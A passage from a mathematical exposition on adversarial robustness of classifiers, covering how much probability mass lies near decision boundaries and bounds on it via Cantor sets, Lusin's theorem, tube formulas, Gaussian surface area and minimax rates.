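The construction also limits how much accuracy is lost by requiring robustness. If an input is in a core, an attacker with r < δ/2 can make g wrong only if f is already wrong on that input. The robust error of g is therefore at most the ordinary error of f plus η. If f is the most accurate classifier possible, this bound implies that, for every data distribution on R^d, the lowest possible robust error tends to the lowest possible ordinary error as r goes to 0.

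At a fixed radius, the two can still be far apart. In the earlier example from Zhang, Xing and colleagues, the correct label alternates in strips of width r. Trimming 0.5% from each end of every strip leaves cores that hold 99% of the data, but the nearest-core rule is robust on all of them only at radii below r/200.

### A boundary that holds half of the data

A fat Cantor set shows how different f and g can be. Start with [0, 1] and remove an open gap of length 1/4 from the middle, leaving [0, 3/8] and [5/8, 1]. Then remove a gap of length 1/16 from the middle of each of these. In general, stage k removes 2^(k−1) gaps of length 4^(−k), one from the middle of each remaining interval. The total length of the gaps is

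1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2,

so the set C of points that remain after all the stages has length 1/2. It is closed because the gaps are open. It contains no interval, since the intervals that remain after stage k are shorter than 2^(−k).

Let the data be uniform on [0, 1], and let f assign class 1 to C and class 0 to the gaps. Every point of C has gap points arbitrarily close to it, so D = C and μ(D) = 1/2. The vulnerable mass of f is therefore at least 50% at every positive radius. Cores inside the class interiors cannot cover any of class 1, because C has no interior.

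C is compact, so the nearest-core rule can use all of it as the core of class 1. The core of class 0 consists of the gaps from the first n stages, each trimmed by 4^(−(n+1)) at both ends. Trimming removes exactly half of each stage-n gap and a smaller share of the wider ones. The trimmed gaps form a finite union of closed intervals whose distance from C is exactly δ = 4^(−(n+1)).

The mass outside the cores is less than 2^(−n). The gaps from later stages have total length 2^(−(n+1)), and trimming the 2^n − 1 earlier gaps removes another 2(2^n − 1)·4^(−(n+1)), which is slightly less than 2^(−(n+1)).

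| Stages kept, n | Mass outside the cores | Radius δ/2 | Vulnerable mass of f at that radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% | 0.031 | 81.3% |
| 3 | 11.7% | 0.0020 | 59.0% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.00012 | 52.3% |
| 8 | 0.39% | 0.0000019 | 50.3% |

Each further stage roughly halves the lost mass but divides the radius by four. For n = 5, the new classifier has 32 class-1 intervals and 62 boundary points inside [0, 1]. It assigns class 1 to all the gaps created after stage 5, which f assigns to class 0, and moves the remaining boundary points slightly into the wider gaps. It disagrees with f on 2.3% of inputs, and its vulnerable mass at r = 0.00012 is about 1.5%.

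Trimming is essential here. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, propose a rule without trimming that assigns each input to the nearer of the two regions where one label is more likely than the other. Inputs far from the other class get a larger safe radius than inputs close to it. They prove that no classifier with the best possible accuracy can have strictly larger robust neighbourhoods around every input. But when the two regions touch, the rule does not guarantee a radius that holds for every input. In the Cantor example, every point of C is at distance 0 from both regions, so its class depends only on the tie-breaking rule, which favours the positive class. If the gaps are the positive class, the rule predicts positive throughout [0, 1] and is wrong on half of the data.

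### Lusin's theorem and the rational numbers

Lusin's theorem is a similar result for real-valued functions. If μ is a probability measure on R^d, then for every Borel function f and every ε > 0 there is a compact set K with μ(K) > 1 − ε such that the restriction of f to K is continuous. Cohn begins the proof with functions that take countably many values. For each of finitely many of these values, Cohn chooses a compact set inside the region where f takes that value. For a classifier, these sets are the compact cores, and their union is K.

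The theorem guarantees that the restriction of f to K is continuous, but f as a function on all of R^d may still be discontinuous at points of K. For example, let f assign class 1 to the rational numbers in [0, 1] and class 0 to the irrationals. Every interval contains both, so the decision boundary is all of [0, 1], and under uniform data the vulnerable mass is 100% at every positive radius. But f is constant on the compact set of irrationals constructed earlier, which has probability at least 1 − ε. Since the rationals have probability zero, no core is needed for class 1. The nearest-core classifier is therefore the constant 0, which agrees with f with probability 1 and has no vulnerable inputs.

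If the data sometimes takes rational values, the replacement is less trivial. Suppose half of the data is still uniform and the other half is rational, with probability 2^(−(j+1)) at q_j. Then {q_1, …, q_6} can serve as the core of class 1, which leaves out 0.8% of the data. The new classifier predicts class 1 only near those six numbers, while every input in [0, 1] is still vulnerable under f.

Lusin's theorem also provides a continuous function on the whole space that agrees with f on K. For two classes with non-empty cores K_0 and K_1, one such function is

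s(x) = dist(x, K_0) / (dist(x, K_0) + dist(x, K_1)).

The score s equals 0 on K_0 and 1 on K_1, and predicting class 1 when s(x) > 1/2 gives the nearest-core rule. For r < δ/2, the score is at least 1 − r/δ within distance r of K_1 and at most r/δ within distance r of K_0.

A neural network can implement a rule with the same guarantee. The universal approximation theorem, stated in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) and discussed in many other works, shows that networks with a continuous, non-polynomial activation function can approximate any continuous function as closely as wanted on a compact set. The points within r of the cores form a compact set in R^d. If a network's output differs from s by less than 1/2 − r/δ on that set, the network predicts the right core's class throughout it, and its vulnerable mass at radius r is at most η. *A Unified DeepONet Framework for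 Logarithmically Stable Infinite-Dimensional Inverse Problems* (2026) takes the same approach for maps between spaces of functions, using Lusin's theorem to find a compact set on which the map is continuous and then approximating it there with a network.

### Why the argument is non-constructive

Choosing the cores requires knowing the true data measure and the exact class regions, and inner regularity gives no procedure for finding the cores from examples. The training examples of each class form a finite and therefore compact set, but if the data has a density, that set has probability zero, so it can't serve as a core. The nearest-example rule is robust on the training examples at any radius below half the distance between classes, but this alone guarantees nothing about new inputs.

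Yang and colleagues measured these distances in four image datasets, defining distance as the largest difference in any coordinate. The smallest distance between training images with different labels was 0.737 in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 0.212 in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Typical attack radii for the two datasets are 0.1 and 0.031. Test images were similarly far from training images of other classes. These measurements make it plausible that a robust and accurate classifier exists for such data. However, the nearest-example rule may still misclassify a test image that is also far from the training images of its own class. Yang and colleagues also make clear that separation in a sample does not establish that the underlying distributions are separated.

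One can instead fix the radius r first and discard as few training examples as possible. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, call this adversarial pruning. They remove the smallest set of examples that leaves differently labelled examples at least 2r apart, then train on the rest. The removed set must contain at least one example from every differently labelled pair that is too close. For two classes, a standard matching algorithm finds the smallest such set efficiently. With three or more classes, finding it is NP-hard, but a greedy method removes at most twice as many examples as necessary. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020) prove that, as the sample grows, suitable nearest-neighbour rules trained on the pruned data approach the best possible robust accuracy for radius r, provided the rules' own robustness is measured at a slightly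 smaller radius.

For a given η, the radius can be arbitrarily small, even when μ and the regions are fully known. Suppose the data is uniform on [0, 1] and f alternates between two classes in stripes of width w. If another classifier agrees with f on a set S and is robust there at radius r, then by the midpoint argument, points of S with different classes are more than 2r apart. For small η, S must therefore leave out a length of about 2r around nearly all of the roughly 1/w boundary points. If S holds 1 − η of the data, r can be at most about ηw/2, which goes to 0 as the stripes get thinner. For η = 1% and w = 0.001, this limit is 0.000005.

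Training may also fail to find a robust network when one exists. *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* proves that for any fixed network architecture, there are uncountably many classification problems on which training produces either an unsuccessful network or a successful but unstable one. Stable and accurate networks exist for these problems, though they can have a different architecture. A certificate for a trained network therefore has to bound that network's own vulnerable mass, for example by estimating it from samples.

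## How surface area, convexity and dimension set the rate

If the decision boundary has measure zero, vulnerable mass tends to zero as r does, but it may do so very slowly. If the boundary is also smooth and has finite area, vulnerable mass shrinks in proportion to r, and the constant is twice the boundary's surface area, weighted by the data density at each point. Bounding vulnerable mass then means bounding this weighted area.

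### The first-order law

Suppose that D is compact and smooth, that μ has a continuous density p, and that the attacker's changes are measured by Euclidean length. Then

μ(V_r) = 2r ∫_D p dσ + o(r),

where σ is surface area and o(r) stands for an error that becomes negligible compared with r as r tends to 0.

*Proof.* If r is small enough, every point x of the tube has a unique nearest point z on D. So x = z + t·n(z), where n(z) is the unit normal to D at z and t lies between −r and r. Using z and t as coordinates multiplies volume by J(z, t) = (1 − tκ_1)⋯(1 − tκ_{d−1}), where the κ_i are the principal curvatures of D at z. Hence

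μ(V_r) = ∫_D ∫_{−r}^{r} p(z + t·n(z)) J(z, t) dt dσ(z).

Since D is compact, p(z + t·n(z)) J(z, t) tends to p(z) uniformly as t tends to 0. The inner integral is therefore 2r·p(z) up to an error that is small compared with r. ∎

For example, let the data be standard normal in the plane, and let D be the unit circle. The circle has length 2π and the density on it is e^(−1/2)/(2π), so the law gives a vulnerable mass of 2r·e^(−1/2), or 12.1% at r = 0.1. The exact value, e^(−0.405) − e^(−0.605), is also 12.1%.

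Without the density, the law describes volume. The limit of the tube's volume divided by 2r is the Minkowski content of D, and for smooth compact surfaces it equals the surface area. Weyl's tube formula of 1939 gives the exact volume at small r. For a closed surface in three-dimensional space, it is

2r · area + (4π/3) · χ · r³,

where χ is the Euler characteristic, which is 2 for a sphere and 0 for a torus. The tube around a torus therefore has volume exactly 2r times the area, until r is so large that the tube runs into itself. In d dimensions the formula is a polynomial in r with only odd powers. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, use it to justify treating the tube volume of a neural network's boundary as a stand-in for its area.

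The rate also depends on the norm that limits the attacker. If the attacker may change every coordinate by up to r, a point can move a distance r‖n‖₁ along the unit normal n, where ‖n‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of n's coordinates. This factor enters the integral and lies between 1 and √d. In 784 dimensions it can reach 28, and for a normal in a random direction it is about √(2d/π), or 22. Burfitt and colleagues prove that it varies little between random hyperplanes in high dimensions, so changing the norm mostly rescales r. (The average they state tends to √(2/π), which is below the minimum possible value of 1, so it needs another factor of √d.) The rest of this section uses Euclidean length unless otherwise stated.

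### Rough boundaries

A boundary can have measure zero and still have infinite area. Its box dimension then gives the rate. Cut space into cubes of side r and count those that meet D. If the count grows like r^(−s) as r shrinks, D has box dimension s. Every point of the tube lies in one of these cubes enlarged threefold, so if the count is at most C·r^(−s) and the density at most M,

μ(V_r) ≤ M · C · 3^d · r^(d−s).

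A smooth compact surface has s = d − 1, which gives the exponent 1 again. The Koch snowflake, a closed curve of infinite length in the plane, has s = log 4/log 3, about 1.26. Its exponent is therefore 0.74, so making r ten times smaller makes the tube's area only about 5.5 times smaller. In the earlier example with boundary points 1, 1/2, 1/3, … on the line, the mass shrank like √r, which corresponds to s = 1/2. The inequality gives the right exponent, but the factor 3^d makes it useless as a certificate in high dimensions.

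### The perimeter in adversarial training

The weighted area also appears in adversarial training, which fits a classifier by minimizing its robust error. For a two-class classifier that predicts label 1 on a set A, Bungert and colleagues show that the boundary error, the probability that an input is correctly classified but vulnerable, equals r · Per_r(A). They call Per_r(A) a nonlocal perimeter. It is the probability, divided by r, that an input either lies in a strip just outside A and has correct label 0 or lies in a strip just inside A and has correct label 1.

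Let p = p_0 + p_1, where p_0 and p_1 are the parts of the density p that belong to the two labels. If both are continuous, the outer strip contributes about r∫_D p_0 dσ and the inner strip about r∫_D p_1 dσ. The perimeter therefore tends to ∫_D p dσ, and the boundary error is about half the vulnerable mass, because the mix of labels is nearly the same on both sides of the boundary. If 70% of the inputs near some point of D have label 1, the classifier labels about 70% of them correctly on one side and about 30% on the other.

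The factor of one half disappears if the label frequencies jump at the boundary. Bungert and Stinson (2022), in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning*, find the limiting perimeter for densities that may jump. In one of their examples, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1, the data are uniform on (−1, 1), with label 1 for negative inputs and label 0 for positive ones. The boundary at 0 classifies everything correctly and has perimeter 1. If the boundary moves slightly to the right, the strip on its left contains only errors and no longer counts toward the perimeter, which drops to 1/2. Bungert and Stinson assign the boundary at 0 the limiting perimeter 1/2 because their notion of limit takes the lowest value that classifiers can reach as they get closer to the original one.

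The vulnerable mass is r for both positions of the boundary. It is also r for a classifier that gets every label in this example wrong, even though that classifier has perimeter 0. A small perimeter in this sense certifies a small vulnerable mass only if the ordinary error is also small.

### Convex regions and the cost of dimension

For convex regions there are bounds that hold at every radius. Let K be a compact convex set in R^d with a nonempty interior and surface area S(K). Steiner's formula says that the set of points within distance r of K has volume

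Vol(K) + r·S(K) + c_2 r² + … + c_d r^d,

where no coefficient is negative. For a unit square this is 1 + 4r + πr²: the square, a rectangle along each side, and a quarter-disc at each corner. The layer outside K therefore has volume at least r·S(K).

The inner layer, which consists of the points of K within r of its boundary, has volume at most r·S(K). To see this for a polytope (a convex region with finitely many flat faces), take a point x in the layer and let z be the nearest boundary point. The ball around x that touches the boundary at z lies inside K, so the segment from x to z is perpendicular to the face containing z. Prisms of height r, one on the inner side of each face, therefore cover the layer, and their volumes add up to r·S(K). Approximation by polytopes extends the bound to all compact convex sets.

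In high dimensions, S(K) can be very large compared with Vol(K). The unit cube in d dimensions has volume 1 and surface area 2d. A uniform random point in the cube is more than r away from every face with probability (1 − 2r)^d, so the inner layer of width r has probability 1 − (1 − 2r)^d, which is 79% when d = 784 and r = 0.001.

If a classifier assigns class 1 to the cube and class 0 to everything outside it, and the data is uniform on the cube, an attacker who changes one pixel by r = 0.001 can change the prediction for 79% of inputs. Reducing the vulnerable mass to 1% would require r = 0.0000064. A classifier that cuts the same cube in half at x_1 = 1/2 has a vulnerable mass of 0.2% at r = 0.001. Both classifiers have a convex region with flat faces, but the first has 1,568 faces close to the data and the second has one.

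High dimension also narrows the range of radii over which the first-order law is accurate. For this cube, the first-order estimate r·S(K) is 1.57, but the inner layer has volume 0.79 and the outer layer 2.96.

Under uniform data, no convex region does much worse than the cube. A lemma in *Some remarks about the maximal perimeter of convex sets* (2019) states that S(K) ≤ d·Vol(K)/R for any convex body K containing a ball of radius R. If K is a polytope, joining the centre of the ball to each face divides K into pyramids. Each pyramid has height at least R and volume equal to its height times its base area divided by d, so summing the volumes gives the bound.

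Suppose the data are uniform on K, and let Q be any convex class region. The part of Q's boundary inside K belongs to the boundary of Q ∩ K. A convex body has no more surface area than a convex body that contains it, so this part has area at most S(K). The same bound holds if Q grows or shrinks by any distance up to r, and integrating over these distances gives μ(V_r) ≤ 2dr/R. Dimension therefore increases the mass near the boundary by at most a factor of d, and this factor can occur for the cube.

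### Normally distributed data

The normal distribution is much kinder to convex regions. If the data is standard normal in R^d, the weighted area ∫_D p dσ is called the Gaussian surface area of the class region. For a half-space at distance b from the origin it equals the one-dimensional normal density at b, which is at most 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. The vulnerable mass is at most 2Φ(r) − 1, and hence at most 0.8r, at every radius and in every dimension. (With changes of up to r in every coordinate, the bound becomes 0.8r√d.)

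**Polytopes.** For a polytope with k faces, the vulnerable mass is at most

2r(√(2 log k) + 2).

*Detailed proof of Nazarov's inequality* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and Kato, 2017) proves the one-sided version of this bound. As *Central Limit Theorems and Bootstrap in High Dimensions* (2014) notes, it goes back to a theorem of Klivans, O'Donnell and Servedio, who credit the proof to Nazarov.

Let K be the polytope, and let K(t) be the polytope obtained by moving every face outwards by t. Every point within r of K lies in K(r), so it is enough to show that the probability of K(t) grows at a rate of at most √(2 log k) + 2. Since K(t) is also a polytope with at most k faces, we only need to prove this bound at t = 0.

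1. The rate at t = 0 is the Gaussian surface area of K, the sum over all faces F of the integral of the density over F. The edges where faces meet contribute only terms of order t² to the probability of the layer.
2. For each face F, let N_F be the set of points outside K whose nearest point in K is in the interior of F. Let h be the distance from the origin to the hyperplane that contains F. Moving a distance t straight out from F multiplies the density by at least e^(−th − t²/2). The integral of this factor over all t > 0 is at least 1/(h + 1), so the integral of the density over F is at most (h + 1)·μ(N_F).
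3. The sets N_F do not overlap, so their probabilities add up to at most 1. The faces with h ≤ √(2 log k) therefore contribute at most √(2 log k) + 1 in total.
4. If h > √(2 log k), the whole hyperplane has Gaussian surface area below 0.4/k. There are at most k such faces, so they contribute less than 0.4.

Moving the faces inwards instead gives the same bound for the inner layer. ∎

This bound shows that a cube can have little vulnerable mass when the data are standard normal. A cube in R^784 centred at the origin holds half of such data if its half-width is about 3.3. It has 1,568 faces, so the bound on its vulnerable mass at r = 0.001 is 1.2%. The actual value is about 0.25%, compared with 79% for the unit cube under uniform data. Most of this difference comes from the lower density near the faces, though the cube for normal data is also wider.

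**General convex regions.** Let Γ(d) be the largest Gaussian surface area of any convex region in R^d. Ball proved in 1993 that Γ(d) ≤ 4d^(1/4), and Nazarov showed in 2003 that the power 1/4 is the right one. Nadimpalli and Pascale (2025), in *On the Maximal Gaussian Perimeter of Convex Sets, Revisited*, give Raič's later bound as the best known:

Γ(d) ≤ √(2/π) + 0.59(d^(1/4) − 1).

A convex region stays convex when it is expanded or shrunk by any distance. The same bound therefore holds for every thin layer within distance r of the boundary, which gives μ(V_r) ≤ 2r·Γ(d) for every r.

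Nazarov's example is a random polytope K, the intersection of random half-spaces whose boundaries are all at distance about d^(1/4) from the origin. Nadimpalli and Pascale explain its large surface area by how fast the probability of K grows when K is magnified by a factor 1 + t. Magnification moves each face outwards by t times its distance from the origin, so this growth rate equals d^(1/4) times the Gaussian surface area. With the right number of half-spaces, the growth rate is of order √d, so the surface area is of order d^(1/4). The number of faces k has to be exponential in √d, which agrees with the polytope bound because √(log k) is then also of order d^(1/4).

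The exact constant is still unknown. Nazarov showed that for large d, Γ(d)/d^(1/4) lies between e^(−5/4), about 0.287, and 0.64. Ivanisvili and Xie (2026), in *Grokability in five inequalities*, raised the lower bound to 0.3126 by tuning Nazarov's construction with help from the language model Grok. *On the reverse isoperimetric inequality in Gauss space* (2025) reports that neither the best constant nor the shape that attains it seems to be known for any fixed dimension.

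The next table gives the resulting upper bounds on vulnerable mass, as multiples of r, for three common image sizes.

| Class region | d = 784 | d = 3,072 | d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-space | 0.8r | 0.8r | 0.8r |
| Polytope with 1,000 faces | 11.4r | 11.4r | 11.4r |
| Any convex region | 6.7r | 9.2r | 23.7r |

The polytope bound does not depend on the dimension d, but for a polytope with 1,000 faces it is tighter than the general bound only when d exceeds about 7,600. Small images have fewer dimensions than that, so the polytope bound does not improve on the general one for them.

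The factor d^(1/4) arises because the attacker can choose a different direction for each input. If the attacker has to add the same vector h to every input, a lemma in *Sharp and explicit Berry–Esseen inequalities over convex sets* (Zhilova, 2026) implies that at most a fraction 0.4‖h‖ of the inputs leave a convex region and at most the same fraction enter it, whatever the dimension. This is because the region is an interval on any line parallel to h, the inputs that leave it start within ‖h‖ of one end, and the density along the line is at most 0.4.

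These bounds are for standard normal data. If every coordinate has standard deviation 0.1 instead of 1, they all become ten times larger, because a given r is ten times larger relative to the spread of the data. For independent coordinates with standard deviations σ_1, …, σ_d, a result of Nazarov's quoted in *On the maximal perimeter of isotropic log-concave probability measures* (2026) implies that the largest weighted area of a convex region is of order (σ_1^(−4) + … + σ_d^(−4))^(1/4). A single coordinate with standard deviation 0.001 makes this expression at least 1,000.

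The same paper covers log-concave distributions, which include the normal distribution and the uniform distribution on any convex body. If the coordinates are uncorrelated with mean 0 and variance 1, the weighted area of a convex region is at most of order d^(3/2). The cube gives an example of order d, so the worst case for this family is far above d^(1/4).

If the data is only close to normal, the bound on vulnerable mass needs an extra term. The tube around a convex region's boundary is one convex set with another removed, so if no convex set's probability differs by more than Δ from its normal value, the vulnerable mass is at most 2r·Γ(d) + 2Δ. The term 2Δ does not shrink with r, and it can't be dropped, because nearly normal data may put positive probability exactly on the boundary. Zhilova bounds Δ for an input that is a normalized sum of n independent, identically distributed vectors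 with uncorrelated coordinates of mean 0 and variance 1. At best, this bound is C·d/√n, where C is a constant between 12 and 15. In 784 dimensions, getting the bound down to 1% takes a sum of about a trillion vectors.

### Votes, polynomials and products

Outside the convex case, surface area can grow much faster. Suppose a classifier predicts class 1 when at least k of m half-spaces contain the input, where k ≤ m/2. *Fooling Thresholds of Halfspaces* (2026) shows that its Gaussian surface area is at most of order k√(log(m/k)). For k = 1, class 0 is a polytope and the bound is again of order √(log m). For k = m/2, the bound is of order m, which is no better than adding up the areas of all m hyperplanes. Some of these classifiers reach order k + √(k log(m/k)), so the bound has the right order when k = m/2.

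If the boundary is the zero set of a polynomial of degree m, its Gaussian surface area is at most m/√(2π), or about 0.4m, in any dimension. Kane (2009), in *The Gaussian Surface Area and Noise Sensitivity of Degree-d Polynomials*, proves this by counting sign changes around a closed curve. If X and Y are independent standard normal inputs, the point cos(φ)X + sin(φ)Y is also standard normal for every φ. As φ goes from 0 to 2π, this point traces a closed curve. On that curve the polynomial becomes a trigonometric polynomial of degree at most m, so its sign changes at most 2m times. Increasing φ by a small angle θ therefore changes the class with probability at most 2m·θ/(2π) = mθ/π.

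For small θ, this step has nearly the same effect as adding normal noise of standard deviation θ to each coordinate. This noise moves an input across a boundary of Gaussian surface area S with probability about 2θS/√(2π). Comparing the two expressions gives S ≤ m/√(2π). A product of m distinct linear functions that vanish at the origin attains the bound.

The first-order law then bounds the vulnerable mass by about 0.8mr when r is small enough. How small r must be depends on the polynomial, so Kane's theorem, unlike the bounds for convex regions, does not give a certificate at a given radius. The degree m can also be large. Lange and Vasilyan warn that learning a half-space by fitting a polynomial can produce a classifier that is accurate but not robust. Their example of a polynomial boundary with high vulnerable mass is the sign of the product x_1x_2⋯x_n.

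By the earlier formula, the vulnerable mass of this classifier under standard normal data is 1 − (2 − 2Φ(r))^n. With n = 10,000 and r = 0.0001,

2Φ(r) − 1 ≈ 0.0000798, and μ(V_r) ≈ 1 − (1 − 0.0000798)^10,000 ≈ 55%.

When n = 10,000 and r = 1/n, a typical input has length √10,000 = 100, so the attacker changes it by one part in a million. The first-order law predicts a vulnerable mass of 80%, which is too high because it adds up 10,000 slabs of probability 0.00798%, one for each coordinate, as if they did not overlap. The vulnerable mass at r = 1/n is close to 1 − e^(−0.8), or about 55%, for this and any other large n.

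Random noise of the same length hardly affects this classifier. Noise of length 0.0001 moves each of the 10,000 coordinates by about 0.000001. Kane's bound with θ = 0.000001 then implies that the class changes for at most about 0.3% of inputs. The attacker does much better by putting the whole change into the coordinate closest to zero.

### Networks with ReLU units

Burfitt and colleagues note that an explicit tube formula is harder to obtain for the piecewise flat boundaries of ReLU networks than for smooth ones. The edges between pieces do not matter to first order in r, so for normally distributed data the vulnerable mass is still about 2r times the boundary's Gaussian surface area. The hard part is bounding that area using the network's size.

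The obvious way to bound the vulnerable mass is to count the network's linear pieces. If the network divides the input space into N cells, a two-class boundary lies in at most N hyperplanes, so the vulnerable mass under standard normal data is at most 0.8Nr at every radius r. This certificate is valid, but N is usually enormous. A single hidden layer of 100 units in R^784 can cut the space into 2^100 cells, about 10^30, and the bound is then below 1 only if r is less than about 10^(−30).

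Counting pieces overestimates the area because many cells contain no boundary, many others contain almost no data, and the count includes the full area of each piece's hyperplane, although the piece may be a tiny fragment of it. If the network's score is linear, for example because the contributions of its units cancel in pairs, the boundary is one hyperplane with Gaussian surface area at most 0.4, however many cells it passes through.

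For one hidden layer of h units, Kane's argument gives a far better estimate. The closed curve through X and Y crosses each unit's hyperplane at most twice, so the hyperplanes divide it into at most 2h arcs. On each arc, the score has the form a·cos(φ) + b·sin(φ) + c, which has at most two zeros unless it is zero throughout. The class therefore changes at most 4h times around the curve, and the Gaussian surface area is at most 0.8h. For 100 units, this gives a surface area of at most 80 and a vulnerable mass of at most about 160r for small r, instead of 10^30·r. The bound is smaller because the curve passes through at most 200 of the 2^100 cells.

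Depth can undo this gain. The zigzag network described earlier has 20 units in ten layers and 1,024 boundary points between 0 and 1. Applied to the first coordinate of standard normal data, it has a Gaussian surface area of about 350, while a single layer of 20 units cannot exceed 16. Any bound that depends only on the number of units and layers must cover networks like this one, so it must grow exponentially with depth. A trained network may have a much smaller boundary than the worst case for its architecture, but showing this requires measuring that network.

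## Learning a classifier with little mass near its boundary

Training determines where the boundary lies, so a learner can aim for both low error and low vulnerable mass. The data limits how well this works, as in the earlier example where the correct label alternates in thin strips.

### Excess risk and vulnerable mass

Let η(x) be the probability that the correct label of input x is 1, where the labels are 0 and 1. The Bayes classifier f* predicts 1 when η(x) ≥ 1/2, and no classifier has a lower ordinary error. The ordinary excess risk of a classifier f is its ordinary error minus that of f*. Its adversarial excess risk is its robust error at radius r, again minus the ordinary error of f*. The comparison by Zhang, Peng and Yang mentioned earlier holds for every classifier and every data distribution:

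½ · (ordinary excess + μ(V_r)) ≤ adversarial excess ≤ ordinary excess + μ(V_r).

*Proof.* Fix an input x and let Δ = |η(x) − 1/2|. The Bayes classifier is wrong at x with probability 1/2 − Δ. The ordinary excess e of f at x is 0 if f agrees with f* there and 2Δ otherwise.

If x is not vulnerable, the attacker cannot change anything, so the adversarial excess at x is also e. If x is vulnerable, the attacker can produce either class and so always causes an error. The adversarial excess at x is then 1 − (1/2 − Δ) = 1/2 + Δ. Since e ≤ 2Δ ≤ 1, this number lies between (e + 1)/2 and e + 1. Averaging over x gives both inequalities. ∎

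The factor of one half comes from label noise. Suppose f is the Bayes classifier f*, so its ordinary excess is zero. If the labels near its boundary are certain, Δ is 1/2 there and the adversarial excess equals the vulnerable mass. If both labels are equally likely there, the adversarial excess is only half the vulnerable mass, because f* was already wrong half the time on those inputs. The proof uses no geometry, so the inequality also holds for discrete inputs such as text.

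### Smoothness, margin and density

The smallest achievable sum of ordinary excess and vulnerable mass depends on how often η can cross 1/2. Zhang, Peng and Yang assume inputs lie in the cube [0, 1]^d, measure perturbations by Euclidean length, and impose three conditions.

- **Smoothness.** Each coordinate j has a smoothness β_j > 0. If β_j ≤ 1, changing coordinate j by t changes η by at most L|t|^(β_j), for a fixed constant L. If β_j > 1, let m be the largest integer below β_j. Then η has m continuous derivatives in that coordinate, all bounded by L, and the m-th changes by at most L|t|^(β_j − m).
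- **Margin.** For some α > 0 and a constant C, the probability that |η(X) − 1/2| ≤ t is at most C·t^α for every t > 0. A larger α means fewer inputs with nearly undecided labels.
- **Density.** The data has a density that lies between two positive constants on the whole cube.

For uniform data on [0, 1], η(x) = x has margin exponent α = 1, because |η(x) − 1/2| ≤ t has probability 2t. The function η(x) = 1/2 + 2(x − 1/2)|x − 1/2| is flatter near the boundary x = 1/2 and has α = 1/2, because the same event has probability √(2t).

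Let β_min and β_max be the smallest and largest of the smoothness exponents β_1, …, β_d, and let β̄ = d/(1/β_1 + … + 1/β_d) be their harmonic mean. The results also assume that αβ̄ ≤ d and α·min(1, β_max) ≤ 1. When all the β_j are equal and the second inequality fails, η cannot cross 1/2 inside the cube, so a constant classifier is optimal at every radius.

### The minimax rate

The minimax rate is the lowest adversarial excess that any learning method can guarantee from n examples, for the worst distribution that meets the conditions. Up to constant factors, Zhang, Peng and Yang show that it is

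n^(−β̄(1+α)/(2β̄+d)) + ψ(r).

The first term is the usual cost of learning from a finite sample. The attack adds ψ(r), which has three forms:

| Condition | ψ(r) |
|---|---|
| αβ_min < 1 | r^(β_min(1+α)/(β_min+1)) |
| αβ_min = 1 and β_min > 1 | r·log(e/r) |
| αβ_min > 1, or αβ_min = 1 and β_min ≤ 1 | r |

For example, when α = 1 and β_min = 1/2, ψ(r) is r^(2/3), so an attack of size 0.001 has an effect of about 0.01, ignoring constants. When α = β_min = 1, the effect is about 0.001.

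Extra smoothness in coordinates other than the roughest reduces only the sampling error. With d = 2, α = 1 and smoothness 1/2 and 2 in the two coordinates, the rate is n^(−0.44) + r^(2/3). Raising the second smoothness from 2 to 10 improves the first term to n^(−0.49) but leaves r^(2/3) unchanged, because an attacker can still move along the roughest coordinate.

The term ψ(r) remains even if the learner knows the distribution exactly. It is also much larger than the corresponding term for an attack that the attacker fixes without looking at the learned classifier. Zhang, Peng and Yang cite earlier work in which that term is r^(β(1+α)) when every coordinate has the same smoothness β ≤ 1. For β = 1, α = 1/2 and r = 0.0001, it equals 0.000001, while ψ(r) = r^(3/4) = 0.001.

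### Erase or retain

The lower bound comes from distributions in which η repeatedly dips below 1/2 along one coordinate. Take β = β_min and an interval J of length at least r. Suppose J contains two parts, each of length about h, with η above 1/2 by about h^β on one and below 1/2 by about h^β on the other. Any classifier must do one of two things on J.

1. *Erase the dip.* If the classifier is constant on J, it is wrong on one of the two parts. This adds about h^β · h = h^(β+1) to its ordinary excess.
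2. *Retain the dip.* If the classifier predicts both classes on J, it has a boundary point there. Every input in J closer than r to that point is vulnerable, which adds a length of order r to the vulnerable mass.

Each interval therefore adds at least about min(h^(β+1), r) to the loss, and with h = r^(1/(β+1)) both options add about r. The M dips fill a set of length about Mh on which |η − 1/2| is at most about h^β. The margin condition limits that length to order h^(αβ), so M can be as large as about h^(αβ−1). The total loss is then Mr = r^(β(1+α)/(β+1)).

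For β = 1, α = 1/2 and r = 0.0001, there are about 10 dips, each about 0.01 wide. Each contributes about 0.0001, for a total of 0.001. When αβ > 1, the construction uses a single crossing, and the total is proportional to r. In the borderline case with β > 1, η can oscillate towards a point with one dip at each of about log(1/r) scales, which explains the logarithm.

A simple method matches this lower bound. It divides the cube into boxes, fits a polynomial to the labels in each box by least squares, and predicts 1 where the polynomial is at least 1/2. If all coordinates have smoothness β, the best box width is of order n^(−1/(2β+d)) or r^(1/(β+1)), whichever is larger. For r = 0.0001 and β = 1, the boxes should be at least about 0.01 wide, a hundred times the perturbation radius. Boxes this wide smooth out small dips that would add more error if kept than if removed.

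In practice α and the β_j are unknown. Zhang, Peng and Yang set aside part of the sample, measure each candidate's robust error on it, and keep the candidate with the lowest. The selected candidate achieves the minimax rate whenever αβ̄ < d. Their bound on the error that selection adds requires only the margin condition, so it applies to any fixed list of candidates if one can compute their robust errors.

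### When the most accurate method is less robust

The box width also controls a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, because narrower boxes follow η more closely but leave more boundary. For β_min ≤ 1 and αβ_min < 1, boxes of width h in the roughest coordinate give an ordinary excess of order h^(β_min(1+α)). If h is at least r, the vulnerable mass is at most of order r·h^(αβ_min−1).

In the example that Zhang, Peng and Yang give, d = 1, β = 1, α = 1/2 and r = n^(−1/2). The orders of magnitude are:

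| Method tuned for | Box width | Ordinary excess | Vulnerable mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | n^(−1/3) | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/3) |
| Robust error | n^(−1/4) | n^(−3/8) | n^(−3/8) |

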